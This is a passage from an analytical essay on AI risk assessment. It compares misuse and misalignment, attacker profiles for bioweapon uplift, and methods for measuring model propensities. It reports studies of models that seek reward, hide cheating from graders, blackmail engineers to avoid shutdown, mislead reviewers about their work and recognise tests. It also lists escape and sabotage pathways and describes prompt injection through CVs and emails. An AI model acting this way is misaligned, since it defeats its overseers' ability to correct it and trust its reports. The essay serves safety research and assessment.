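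Krueger asked whether "intend" meant that people sought an outcome or only that they could have predicted it, which seems to be the crux. Byrnes described a war in which two countries each tell their AI systems to win, the systems obey, and the crossfire wipes out humanity, an outcome neither country sought. He accepted that "accident vs. misuse" is not a good dichotomy for existential risk, but still saw a fairly solid difference between AI systems that do what their designers intended and ones that do things their designers never wanted.

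The law recognizes cases between intended harm and accident. A comment on the post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five grades: intent, oblique intent (harm is a known side effect), recklessness (harm is a known risk), negligence (harm is a risk the person should have known about) and accident. Misuse as defined in the first section covers only intent.

Grace (2020) gives an example that falls into this gap. Bob can buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will determine whether his business thrives or struggles. He suspects that if everyone does this, such systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles despite climate change. Eventually the systems put all the resources in the universe into keeping 21st-century businesses nominally successful. The AI had the strange values, but people like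 Bob knowingly chose the outcome, and legislators who left the decision to Bob may have done so by mistake. Rather than a corner case, Grace considers this "a natural way for the future to be destroyed in an economy".

Bob's AI is misaligned under the definitions used here if its makers did not intend those ends. But calling it misaligned doesn't help much in dealing with Bob. Vetting would not stop him, because he wishes nobody any harm, and warning him that the system is misaligned would add little, because he already suspects it.

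An assessor can include some of these incentives in a source-specific estimate. If competition led companies to grant a high level of access in 100,000 deployments instead of the 10,000 in the earlier example, the misalignment term would rise from 0.01 to 0.1, even though the model's capabilities and propensities had not changed. The formula is less suited to a gradual loss of control like the one in Grace's story, where it is hard to identify a single attempt.

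This use of structural causes fits the argument of *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which treats structure as a perspective that can be applied to any risk, including misuse and accidents. On that view, asking what proportion of AI risk is structural makes little sense, and Krueger's claim about the large majority would need rewording. One could still ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk.

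### Three mixed cases

Suppose an employee of an AI company secretly trains a model to serve the employee's own interests. Banerjee and Aarne call the most advanced version of this a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which the model schemes for the employee across many situations without needing a trigger. They thought that the models of the time could not do this but that models might be able to in the near future. This is misuse because a person intends the harm, but the model then acts alone against the wishes of the company and its users. An assessor looking for misuse in users' requests would find nothing, since the insider doesn't have to send any. Testing for misalignment would at least involve examining the model, but the assessor might trust the people who trained it. That trust is most dangerous when the insider is an executive who can override security controls and influence internal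 reviews. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats secret loyalties as one of three risk factors for a coup, and Anthropic puts deliberately engineered misalignment in its own category.

A thief who steals a model's weights and retrains it bypasses any vetting of users by the developer, and the retrained model may not have the propensities the developer measured. The retraining could also go wrong and leave the thief with a system whose goals neither the thief nor the developer chose. Bensinger's rule would class that as an accident, even though it began with a crime. An assessor who treated misuse and misalignment separately could easily leave out the path from one to the other. In a milder real case, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based firms of extracting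 capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT on a large scale. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so it does not require the weights. The resulting models need not share the dispositions that the original developers tested.

The third case is an agent that follows instructions planted in something it reads. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no built-in way to separate its instructions from the material it is working on. Attackers have begun to try this with emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections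 Inside Phishing Emails*). Vetting users would miss the attacker, who is not a user. Testing what the agent does of its own accord could also miss the problem, because the agent has no harmful goal until it reads the message. The assessor also needs to know how much untrusted text the agent reads and what it is permitted to do while reading it. David C passes on the rule that an AI system processing information from somebody should have no more privileges than that person.

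Classifying each path by where it starts, as suggested earlier, would put all three cases under misuse. That prevents double counting, but not all the remedies lie with users. Shah and colleagues expect that combining the countermeasures for each component will mostly be enough for mixed cases, though they leave open whether some combinations need additional ones. The formula also needs correcting, because it counts users as the opportunities for misuse, while the opportunities to hijack an agent are the emails, web pages and documents through which a stranger can reach it.

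Banerjee and Aarne avoid much of this trouble by listing actors instead of categories. Their list puts misaligned AI agents beside nation-states, insiders and terrorist organisations, since a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training just as a foreign spy might. For each actor, they consider its motives, technical skill, resources and means of access, and what would happen if it were caught. They judge nation-states the most likely to attack a model's integrity, and think terrorists less likely to succeed. They leave cybercriminals off the list of main threats because there is little money in such attacks.

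## The case for modelling human actors separately

A list of actors is useful only if the actors differ in ways that change the risk. People who might misuse an AI system differ in their skills, equipment, money and patience, and in whether they want to hurt anyone. They also differ in what they could do without AI. An assessor needs to know this to work out uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than without it. A virologist who can already make a dangerous virus gains little from a model that explains how, and someone with no laboratory may also gain little because they have nowhere to carry out the instructions.

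### One system and three kinds of user

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how a hypothetical AI system would change the risk that a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic. The system could coach people through laboratory work and help them plan an attack. Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, divided potential attackers into three groups:

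| Group | Number of people | Could make a virus without the AI | Could make one with it | Would try in a given year, per million able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3, with or without the AI |
| Science, technology, engineering and maths graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03, rising to 0.06 with the AI |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01, rising to 0.02 with the AI |

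PhDs gain the most from the AI in percentage points (20) but the least as a ratio, since the number of capable PhDs doubles while the number of capable science graduates rises elevenfold. Multiplying the columns together gives the number of people who are both able and willing to try. The AI reduces the PhDs' share of this group from about half to about a tenth, and science graduates then make up about 70%. The AI would therefore change who the typical attacker is, which a capability score does not show.

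The same test score can also imply different amounts of uplift for different actors. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a virology test on which human experts scored 22%. The model might be a better adviser than any a novice could hire, but the novice may not notice when it is wrong. An expert team would notice, and might save a good deal of time. A state weapons programme may already employ better specialists and lack something other than expertise.

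Anthropic ran separate trials for different kinds of attackers. In one, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, though every participant made critical errors. In another, PhD-level experts used a model on a harder problem and made an average of 5.6 critical errors. Anthropic treats 1.8 or more as ruling out the capability it fears. Opus 4.6 also scored 0.60 on a test of creative biological design, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. But specialists who spent two days trying to get new weapon ideas from it found that it helped mainly with speed and breadth and did not consistently produce anything new.

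### Anthropic's two weapons threat models

Anthropic's February 2026 report has separate threat models for two kinds of attacker. In the first, individuals or small groups with limited resources use AI to obtain known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left out nuclear and radiological weapons because access to materials limits those attackers more than knowledge does. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

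For its weaker models, Anthropic's reason was that they could not help such people much, even with no restrictions. It conceded that its stronger models might significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree. Its argument for those models relied instead on safeguards, mainly classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, and on an assumption about how an attacker would work. It expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked only briefly would be of little use. Anthropic would be less confident if an attacker could get a workable plan in one sitting.

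The second threat model concerns moderately resourced attackers, such as teams backed by experts, who develop new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic rated this risk "low", but "with substantial uncertainty". It judged that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to help such a team substantially. It also thought the whole sequence highly unlikely, since someone would have to run a well-resourced programme in breach of international agreements, succeed, and then release the weapon, deliberately or by accident. The argument relied little on safeguards. Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to all the relevant uses, because doing so could hold back a lot of beneficial research.

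Both ratings are for the same model in the same field, but different changes would make them wrong. A more capable successor to Opus 4.6 could remove the main reason for the second rating while leaving the first mostly intact, and a widely available jailbreak would do the reverse. An assessor who used one threshold for biological capability would miss this difference.

Anthropic has also changed its definition of the second threshold. When added in March 2025, the threshold covered models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". By February 2026, Anthropic's example was an expert-backed team. On 26 May 2026, it revised the threshold again, "to better track the threat model of concern". These changes affect what evaluators need to test for, because a state programme already has staff and facilities that a private team may lack. They also make it harder to compare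 assessments from one year to the next.

### Which attacker a test assumes

Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, as Ziosi and colleagues note. But a test of misuse always assumes some attacker, whether or not the tester says so. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the three main methods make different assumptions:

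- Automated tests give the model questions or tasks with no person involved, so they miss the back-and-forth of a real project.
- In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker, and the results depend on which specialists take part.
- Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who do not, and the results apply to people like the participants.

Even a technical setting, such as the number of attempts a model gets at a task, can reflect an assumption about the attacker. If a tester gives the model 100 attempts and counts any success, the test represents an attacker with the time and money for 100 attempts. Five attempts would better represent an attacker with less money or time.

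Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before they run the test, using six attributes with four or five levels each:

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts an existing chatbot | Extends what anyone can do with AI |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Mastery of the field |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 people or more |
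| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months |

Zhang aims the proposal especially at developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Zhang gives two examples of attackers whom a developer might loosely call "moderately capable". One is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone, with access to a university laboratory but little money. The other is a group of five criminals with decent funds and AI skills but little knowledge of their target. The researcher already knows the science, so a test for this case should measure how much the model helps with planning, and its participants should have expertise. A test for the criminals should measure whether the model supplies the knowledge they lack.

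This is a clear improvement on phrases such as "well-resourced actor", which developers often leave undefined. However, all six attributes describe an actor's ability to do harm rather than the wish to do it. In the formula given earlier, they help estimate whether an attempt succeeds but are of little use for estimating how many attempts to expect. The levels are also tricky to apply. Zhang puts the graduate researcher at the level for people who run their own AI models, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chatbots.

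### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that provides the best public evidence on how test scores relate to what novices can do. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They had safety training but no instruction in the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers.

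The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference.

There was no significant difference on any single task either, though the AI group did better on four of the five. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a significant difference. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

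This is weak evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had expected about 19% of people to finish the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The trial is better evidence against a large absolute effect. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% range for the difference between the groups of ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better. Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, had based his estimate on a system that raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus by ten percentage points. If the trial's participants are comparable to science graduates, the models of mid-2025 probably fell short of that. The trial was also easier in some ways than actually making a virus, because participants did not have to obtain materials,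 set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

Hong and colleagues chose these models for their high scores on biology tests. Zhang describes another trial in which some of the same models made novices about four times as accurate on written biosecurity tasks. Much of that advantage seems to disappear in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did no better in cell culture than those who used them less.

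An assessor who estimates novice uplift directly from a test score will therefore probably overestimate the uplift. The trial did not include experts, and the same method could underestimate their uplift because they can catch the model's mistakes.

The trial also used old models. Participants got access to the last of them, Claude Opus 4.1, on 18 August 2025, four days before the trial ended. AI has advanced a great deal since then and people have had more practice using it, so the trial is a poor guide to how much novices would gain now. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case. A newer model that could watch a novice work and correct mistakes might close much of the gap between written tests and laboratory results, but testing this would require another trial.

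### Attackers who adapt

Terrorism analysts have had a similar dispute about how to use estimates of human behaviour. One common method estimates risk by multiplying threat (how likely an attack is), vulnerability (how likely it is to succeed) and consequence (how much damage it would do). This works well for floods, because a weak levee does not make high water more likely, but a terrorist who learns that a target is weak is more likely to choose it.

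The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to think about risk, but concluded that multiplying them was not an adequate way to calculate terrorism risk. The factors depend on one another, and a defence that changes one also changes the others. Cox's *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008) had made the same criticism, and added that a defender cannot use the resulting scores to work out how best to divide a budget.

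The formula given earlier is also a product, so it has the same weakness. If a better model doubles attackers' chance of success, and this attracts twice as many attackers, the risk quadruples. Righetti allows for something like this by assuming that AI would double the share of capable science graduates who try.

Attackers who change their methods are harder to allow for. In the earlier example, ten attackers a year each had one chance in 1,000 of success, which gave 0.01 expected catastrophes a year. Suppose they all use the same method, A, and that another method, B, would work once in 2,000 attempts. If the developer blocks A completely and the attackers all switch to B, the risk falls to 0.005. An assessor who assumes that nobody will switch would put it at zero.

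Cox recommends that defenders predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choose a defence on that basis. In this example, making A half as likely to work would reduce the risk as much as blocking it completely, because attackers could then do equally well with B. Once A is reduced to that level, the developer should work on both. But to predict a best response, an assessor has to know something about what attackers want and what they can find out, since a novice might never discover B.

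A misaligned AI system could also adapt if it knew how its developer monitored it, so this argument supports modelling any intelligent adversary, human or not. It still favours separate models, because the AI's best response would depend on its goals and permissions, while a human attacker's would depend on money and the risk of arrest.

### Thin data and models that anyone can get

Assessors who prefer to start from capability can fairly reply that nobody has the data to model attackers well. Righetti estimated that his hypothetical system would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker from 0.15% to about 1%, but his 90% range for the second figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, a factor of about 85. According to the National Research Council, a factor of three to ten or more is not uncommon in mature risk assessments. The terrorism records behind Zhang's time levels had usable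 information on timing for only 272 of 1,360 cases. Uplift is also hard to estimate. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said this was partly because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words.

The National Research Council found that the Department of Homeland Security's estimates of the terrorist threat depended on which experts happened to be available. For some grants, the Federal Emergency Management Agency cut the weight it gave to threat from 0.20 to 0.10 so that its priorities would depend less on assumptions about attackers.

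Giving poor estimates less weight is sensible, but ignoring attackers would mean treating unlikely attacks as seriously as likely ones. Some conclusions are also less uncertain than the totals, because an assessor can be very unsure how many terrorists there are and still have a reasonable idea of how much a system would help them. Righetti estimated that the AI system made an epidemic about seven times as likely. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed his work, and their median estimates imply a factor of about six, though seeing his analysis may have influenced them.

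The other objection is that asking who will use a model may seem pointless once its developer releases the weights. Anyone can then download them and remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither vet users nor take the weights back.

But people with the same model are not equally dangerous. Righetti already assumes that all three groups can use the AI without restrictions, and the estimates for the groups still differ greatly. Releasing a model's weights widens the range of attackers to consider, adding people who can retrain the model and people who will have better tools in a few years. Anthropic removed some dangerous material from its training data, but thought it plausible that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could undo this. These are good reasons to demand a much larger safety margin before releasing a model's weights than before offering it through a company's own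 servers.

The risk from theft depends even more on who the actor is. Anthropic believes that most attackers would find it difficult to steal its weights, but makes an exception for sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers. It also thinks it unlikely that a thief could make a stolen model widely available without Anthropic noticing and trying to shut it down. The first people to use a stolen model would therefore probably be few and highly capable, so a trial with novices would reveal little about what these users could do with it.

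## The case for modelling the AI's own tendencies separately

A terrorist who misuses an AI system already wanted to kill people before using it. If an AI system pursues harmful ends of its own, it acquired them in training, so an assessor can look for them in the system and in the records of how its developer made it. The case for estimating misalignment separately is that systems with the same score on a capability test can differ greatly in these ends, in the situations they encounter and in the access they have.

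### Same capabilities, different risk

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They trained one to please its grader (the automated process that scores a model's work during training), one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Then they led each version to believe that these parties disagreed about a trivial point of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or in a single expression. Each version sided with the party it had learned to please. Both styles produce working code, so a test of coding ability would hardly distinguish the three versions.

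A system can also behave badly in some situations and well in others. Mowshowitz describes an experiment from Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* in which researchers trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward. When the setting included anything like a grader, the model more often did whatever would raise its score. If researchers told it they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating. Without a grader, it still looked fairly well aligned. Two companies could face quite different risks from the same model, depending on how much their work resembled a graded exercise.

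Risk also depends on how much access a model has, and a better-behaved model may be given more. In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it believed the model had no significant coherent misaligned goals, but probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Anthropic compared it to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs.

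In the earlier example, 10,000 high-access deployments gave 0.01 expected catastrophes a year. Suppose a new model makes attempts only a tenth as often, but people trust it enough to give it high access in 300,000 deployments. The figure rises to 0.03.

### One model in ten thousand deployments

Copies of one model share their weights, so a harmful tendency in one is probably present in all, whereas police who arrest one terrorist learn little about what the others intend. A milder case is probably more realistic than the first section's example, in which every copy attempted a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that training has given the model a harmful tendency that leads it to attempt a catastrophe in 1% of deployments, and that without the tendency it never makes an attempt.

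| | Each deployment independent | One shared tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attempts in a year | 0.1 | 0.1 (a 0.1% chance of about 100) |
| Expected catastrophes, if one attempt in ten succeeds | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one catastrophe | About 1% | About 0.1% |
| Expected number, if there is at least one | About 1 | About 10 |

Both columns have the same expected number of catastrophes, but a government would prepare for the two cases differently. It might be able to recover from disasters that come one at a time but not from ten at once.

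Timing also makes a large difference. If the attempts came one after another, and the developer noticed the first and withdrew the model, only that attempt could succeed, and the expected number of successes would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001. If all hundred came within an hour, the developer would probably withdraw the model too late. The example also assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but attempts that relied on the same weakness in the defences would tend to succeed or fail together.

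A shared tendency is easier to find before deployment, though. If it shows up in 1% of deployments, 300 realistic tests have about a 95% chance of revealing it. A tester looking for independent failures that occur at a rate of one in 100,000 would need about 300,000 tests for the same chance. This is a strong practical reason to study the model itself, as long as it behaves in tests as it would in deployment.

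### Anthropic's misalignment argument of August 2026

Anthropic has published the fullest attempt to estimate this kind of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had turned the argument into eight numbered claims about two models, Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

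The threat model is an AI system with powerful access inside an organisation that uses this access to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic lists eight pathways, which fall into pairs:

- The model does deliberately poor work across safety research in general, or undermines particular pieces of it.
- It leaves backdoors in code, or poisons training data, to help future misaligned models.
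- It copies itself out of the company and operates on its own, or keeps running inside the company without permission.
- It undermines research at other major AI developers, or decisions within major governments.

Anthropic treats misalignment as a property of a specific computation that a model performs in a specific context. A computation is misaligned if it can influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. A hidden scheme therefore counts as misaligned even if the output looks harmless, but an honest mistake does not. Mowshowitz likes the definition but relays a difficulty that the AI safety researcher Nate Soares raised, which is that an AI might create misaligned helper agents through carelessness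 without being misaligned itself.

#### The factors

The total risk is the expected harm from all misaligned computations, after safeguards. Anthropic separates misalignment that arises naturally from misalignment that someone engineered, for example by poisoning the training data. It argues that the engineered kind poses a low risk because it would be hard to plant undetected and few people would want the resulting catastrophe. It also argues that its eight pathways cover the natural kind well enough.

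That leaves natural misalignment acting through the eight pathways. Anthropic calls a form of misalignment "known" if there is reason to think it exists. It calls a form "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing would probably bring it out, and "context-dependent" if it needs conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each form,

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it exists × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

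The ratings below follow from Anthropic's claims.

| Form of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it exists | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with the harm | Low when combined with the chance | Low |

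Known misalignment is mostly undramatic. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes agents that play down problems in their own work. Some wrote reports that convinced reviewers they had achieved something they had not, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that kind of cheating. Anthropic considers such behaviour concerning but far short of catastrophic.

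For the unknown forms, Anthropic relies partly on evidence from the training process and tests of the finished models. Earlier models with similar training had also shown no severe pervasive misalignment, and when Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, the results were not subtle. Anthropic is less confident about context-dependent misalignment, partly because that form would be rarer and harder to find.

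#### How well the factors hold up

As Mowshowitz points out, the formula is an accounting identity, so the argument is only as good as its inputs. He disagrees most clearly with the claim that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists, it has already got past everything that should have revealed it, and he sees little reason to expect the remaining safeguards to catch it.

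He seems right about this, but it may not change the total much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the misalignment has a 0.1% chance of existing and would cause one catastrophe unless safeguards prevented it. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.0002 if safeguards work 80% of the time and 0.0008 if they work 20% of the time. An assessor who thought the misalignment had a 1% chance of existing would get a higher number, 0.002, even with the better safeguards.

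A mistake in Anthropic's first claim, that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, would matter more. Suppose the expected number of catastrophes is 0.0005 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. For an assessor who is 99% sure of the claim, the overall expected number is about 0.001, half of which comes from the 1% chance of being wrong. At 90% confidence, it is more than five times as large. The claim is the inability argument applied to concealment instead of to weapons or hacking.

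A capability test for misuse is not enough to assess the risk of misalignment, because it covers different abilities. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview includes separate assessments of opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action. A model's ability to keep secrets from its developer, for example, would be of little use to someone trying to make a virus.

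Anthropic's argument about safeguards also depends on whether an act can be undone. For most reversible threats, it expects that a misaligned model would need many attempts and that people would notice at least one and respond. If each attempt had only a 5% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one in a hundred would be 99%. But a single successful escape may be enough to cause permanent harm, so Anthropic makes a separate argument for irreversible threats. Mowshowitz doubts even the argument for reversible threats, because a dangerous attempt might look like the minor misbehaviour that the company already sees and tolerates.

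He objects to the list of pathways for a similar reason, which is that a developer that prepares for eight named dangers has learned little about how it would handle a ninth. He also thinks the threat model focuses too much on an AI that intends damage. In his reading, most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face was incidental to what the models were trying to do. And he doubts that it is safe to set aside engineered misalignment, since someone might introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and get a much worse result. That risk depends on people, so an assessor would need the kind of actor model described in the previous section.

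#### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic thought its claims implied a very low risk from the covered pathways but rated the overall risk "low", which Axios noted was up from "very low" in the previous assessment. Anthropic later attributed the rating to increased uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces those incidents partly to operational security failures and partly to two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

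The rise shows what a separate estimate is for. Anthropic already knew that its models could hack, so a rating based only on capability would not have needed to change. The incidents were evidence about what the models would do when they misjudged their situation, and about how quickly Anthropic would notice.

The meaning of the new rating is less clear. Mowshowitz observes that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", and he would lean towards "medium". He adds that Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as low, so the total could hardly have been very low. Anthropic also reclassified the February risk as "low" in hindsight, which makes it harder to tell how much the risk itself had risen.

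Outsiders are not well placed to settle this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

### Measuring a tendency

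A separate estimate of misalignment is mostly guesswork if nobody can measure propensities. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI offer the best evidence that researchers can measure at least one of them. They studied reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests have trouble detecting this because a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

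Their method is to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes too:

1. They describe a fictional world in which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second world in which the two preferences are swapped.
2. A language model expands each description into thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never how AI models respond.
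3. The researchers train one copy of the model on documents from each world.
4. Both copies do the same task, and the researchers compare how often each one takes the action in question.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but the model might not have believed it, or might have realised it was being tested. In one example, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that choice. The method also has to describe two parties with conflicting preferences, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

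Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. The run used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. It was aimed at improving capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had explicitly promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the work only by breaking that promise.

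| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore the more honest of the two when it believed that honesty was to its advantage. A tester who saw only that condition would have concluded that training had improved the model.

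The model also sided increasingly with the grader on coding style as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied across the 14 coding evaluations. When the documents set users against leadership or a fictional European law, with no grader involved, the gaps stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more suggestible. In a separate experiment, a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests for reward shifted in the grader's favour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

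This is good evidence that training changes propensities and that researchers can detect the change. It does not give the chance of an attempt, which the formula requires. Breaking a promise in a coding exercise is very different from attempting a catastrophe, and nobody knows how to convert the rate of the first into the chance of the second. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. An assessor can use such results more confidently to compare two models, or two stages of training, than to estimate the chance of an attempt for either.

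### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers try to improve a model's propensities as well as measure them. Lindsey (2026) works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

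Assessors face a problem because training may improve a model's behaviour in a test but do little to improve it elsewhere. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes an Anthropic study in which leading models blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown in fictional scenarios. Training a model on similar scenarios suppressed the blackmail but did not reduce misalignment in separate audits that the training had not covered. Teaching models the reasons for good behaviour seems to carry over better to other situations.

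OpenAI tried to influence a model earlier in training, through "alignment midtraining" on documents that depict AI systems behaving well or badly. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the documents about bad behaviour made the model less aligned in situations close to those depicted, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, training on documents about good behaviour gave about the same scores as training on documents about bad behaviour. OpenAI describes these results as early and still hopes that other versions of the method will work better.

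Poor generalisation also limits how far bad tendencies spread, as the Opus 4.8 experiment suggests. But it makes an assessor's job harder, because good or bad behaviour in one setting is weaker evidence of how a system will behave in another. Evidence from the settings where the system will have high access is therefore much more useful than a general score.

### What a clean record is worth

Sceptics of separate assessment argue that a lack of observed misbehaviour proves little. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that Anthropic's misalignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a rate of 0%, but that the model had recognised it was being tested. A model may be cautious only because somebody seems to be watching, or because it has too little power to gain from misbehaving. Mowshowitz points out that "context-dependent" misalignment would include a model that behaves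 badly only when it is confident that it is not being tested.

Even if an AI has no such awareness, testers cannot try everything. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that current methods estimate the chance of rare catastrophic behaviour by looking for inputs that cause it, but there are so many possible inputs that a thorough search may be impossible.

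A clean record is evidence against misalignment to the extent that a misaligned model would have failed to produce one. In the shared-weights example, the model had a 0.1% chance of having a tendency that showed itself in 1% of deployments. If the model passes 300 tests without an attempt, that is evidence against the tendency to the extent that a model with the tendency would have made an attempt in those tests.

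| How often a model with the tendency recognises a test and behaves well | Chance that it passes all 300 tests | Chance that the tendency exists, after the tests | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 0.005% | 0.0005 |
| Nine times in ten | 74% | 0.074% | 0.0074 |
| Always | 100% | 0.1% | 0.01 |

The tests cut the estimated risk by a factor of about twenty if the model never recognises them. Most of that reduction is lost if it recognises nine in ten, and all of it if it recognises every one. The relevant rate is that of a dangerously misaligned model, which may recognise tests much more often than an ordinary model does. Mowshowitz makes this point against Anthropic's claim that awareness of tests only partly undermines its results.

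Researchers can partly avoid the problem by using evidence that doesn't depend on how the model chooses to behave. Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs instead of asking it to reveal them. Anthropic looked inside Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, that it was taking a grader into account, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Such methods are becoming more necessary. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who rely on reading that reasoning may miss more.

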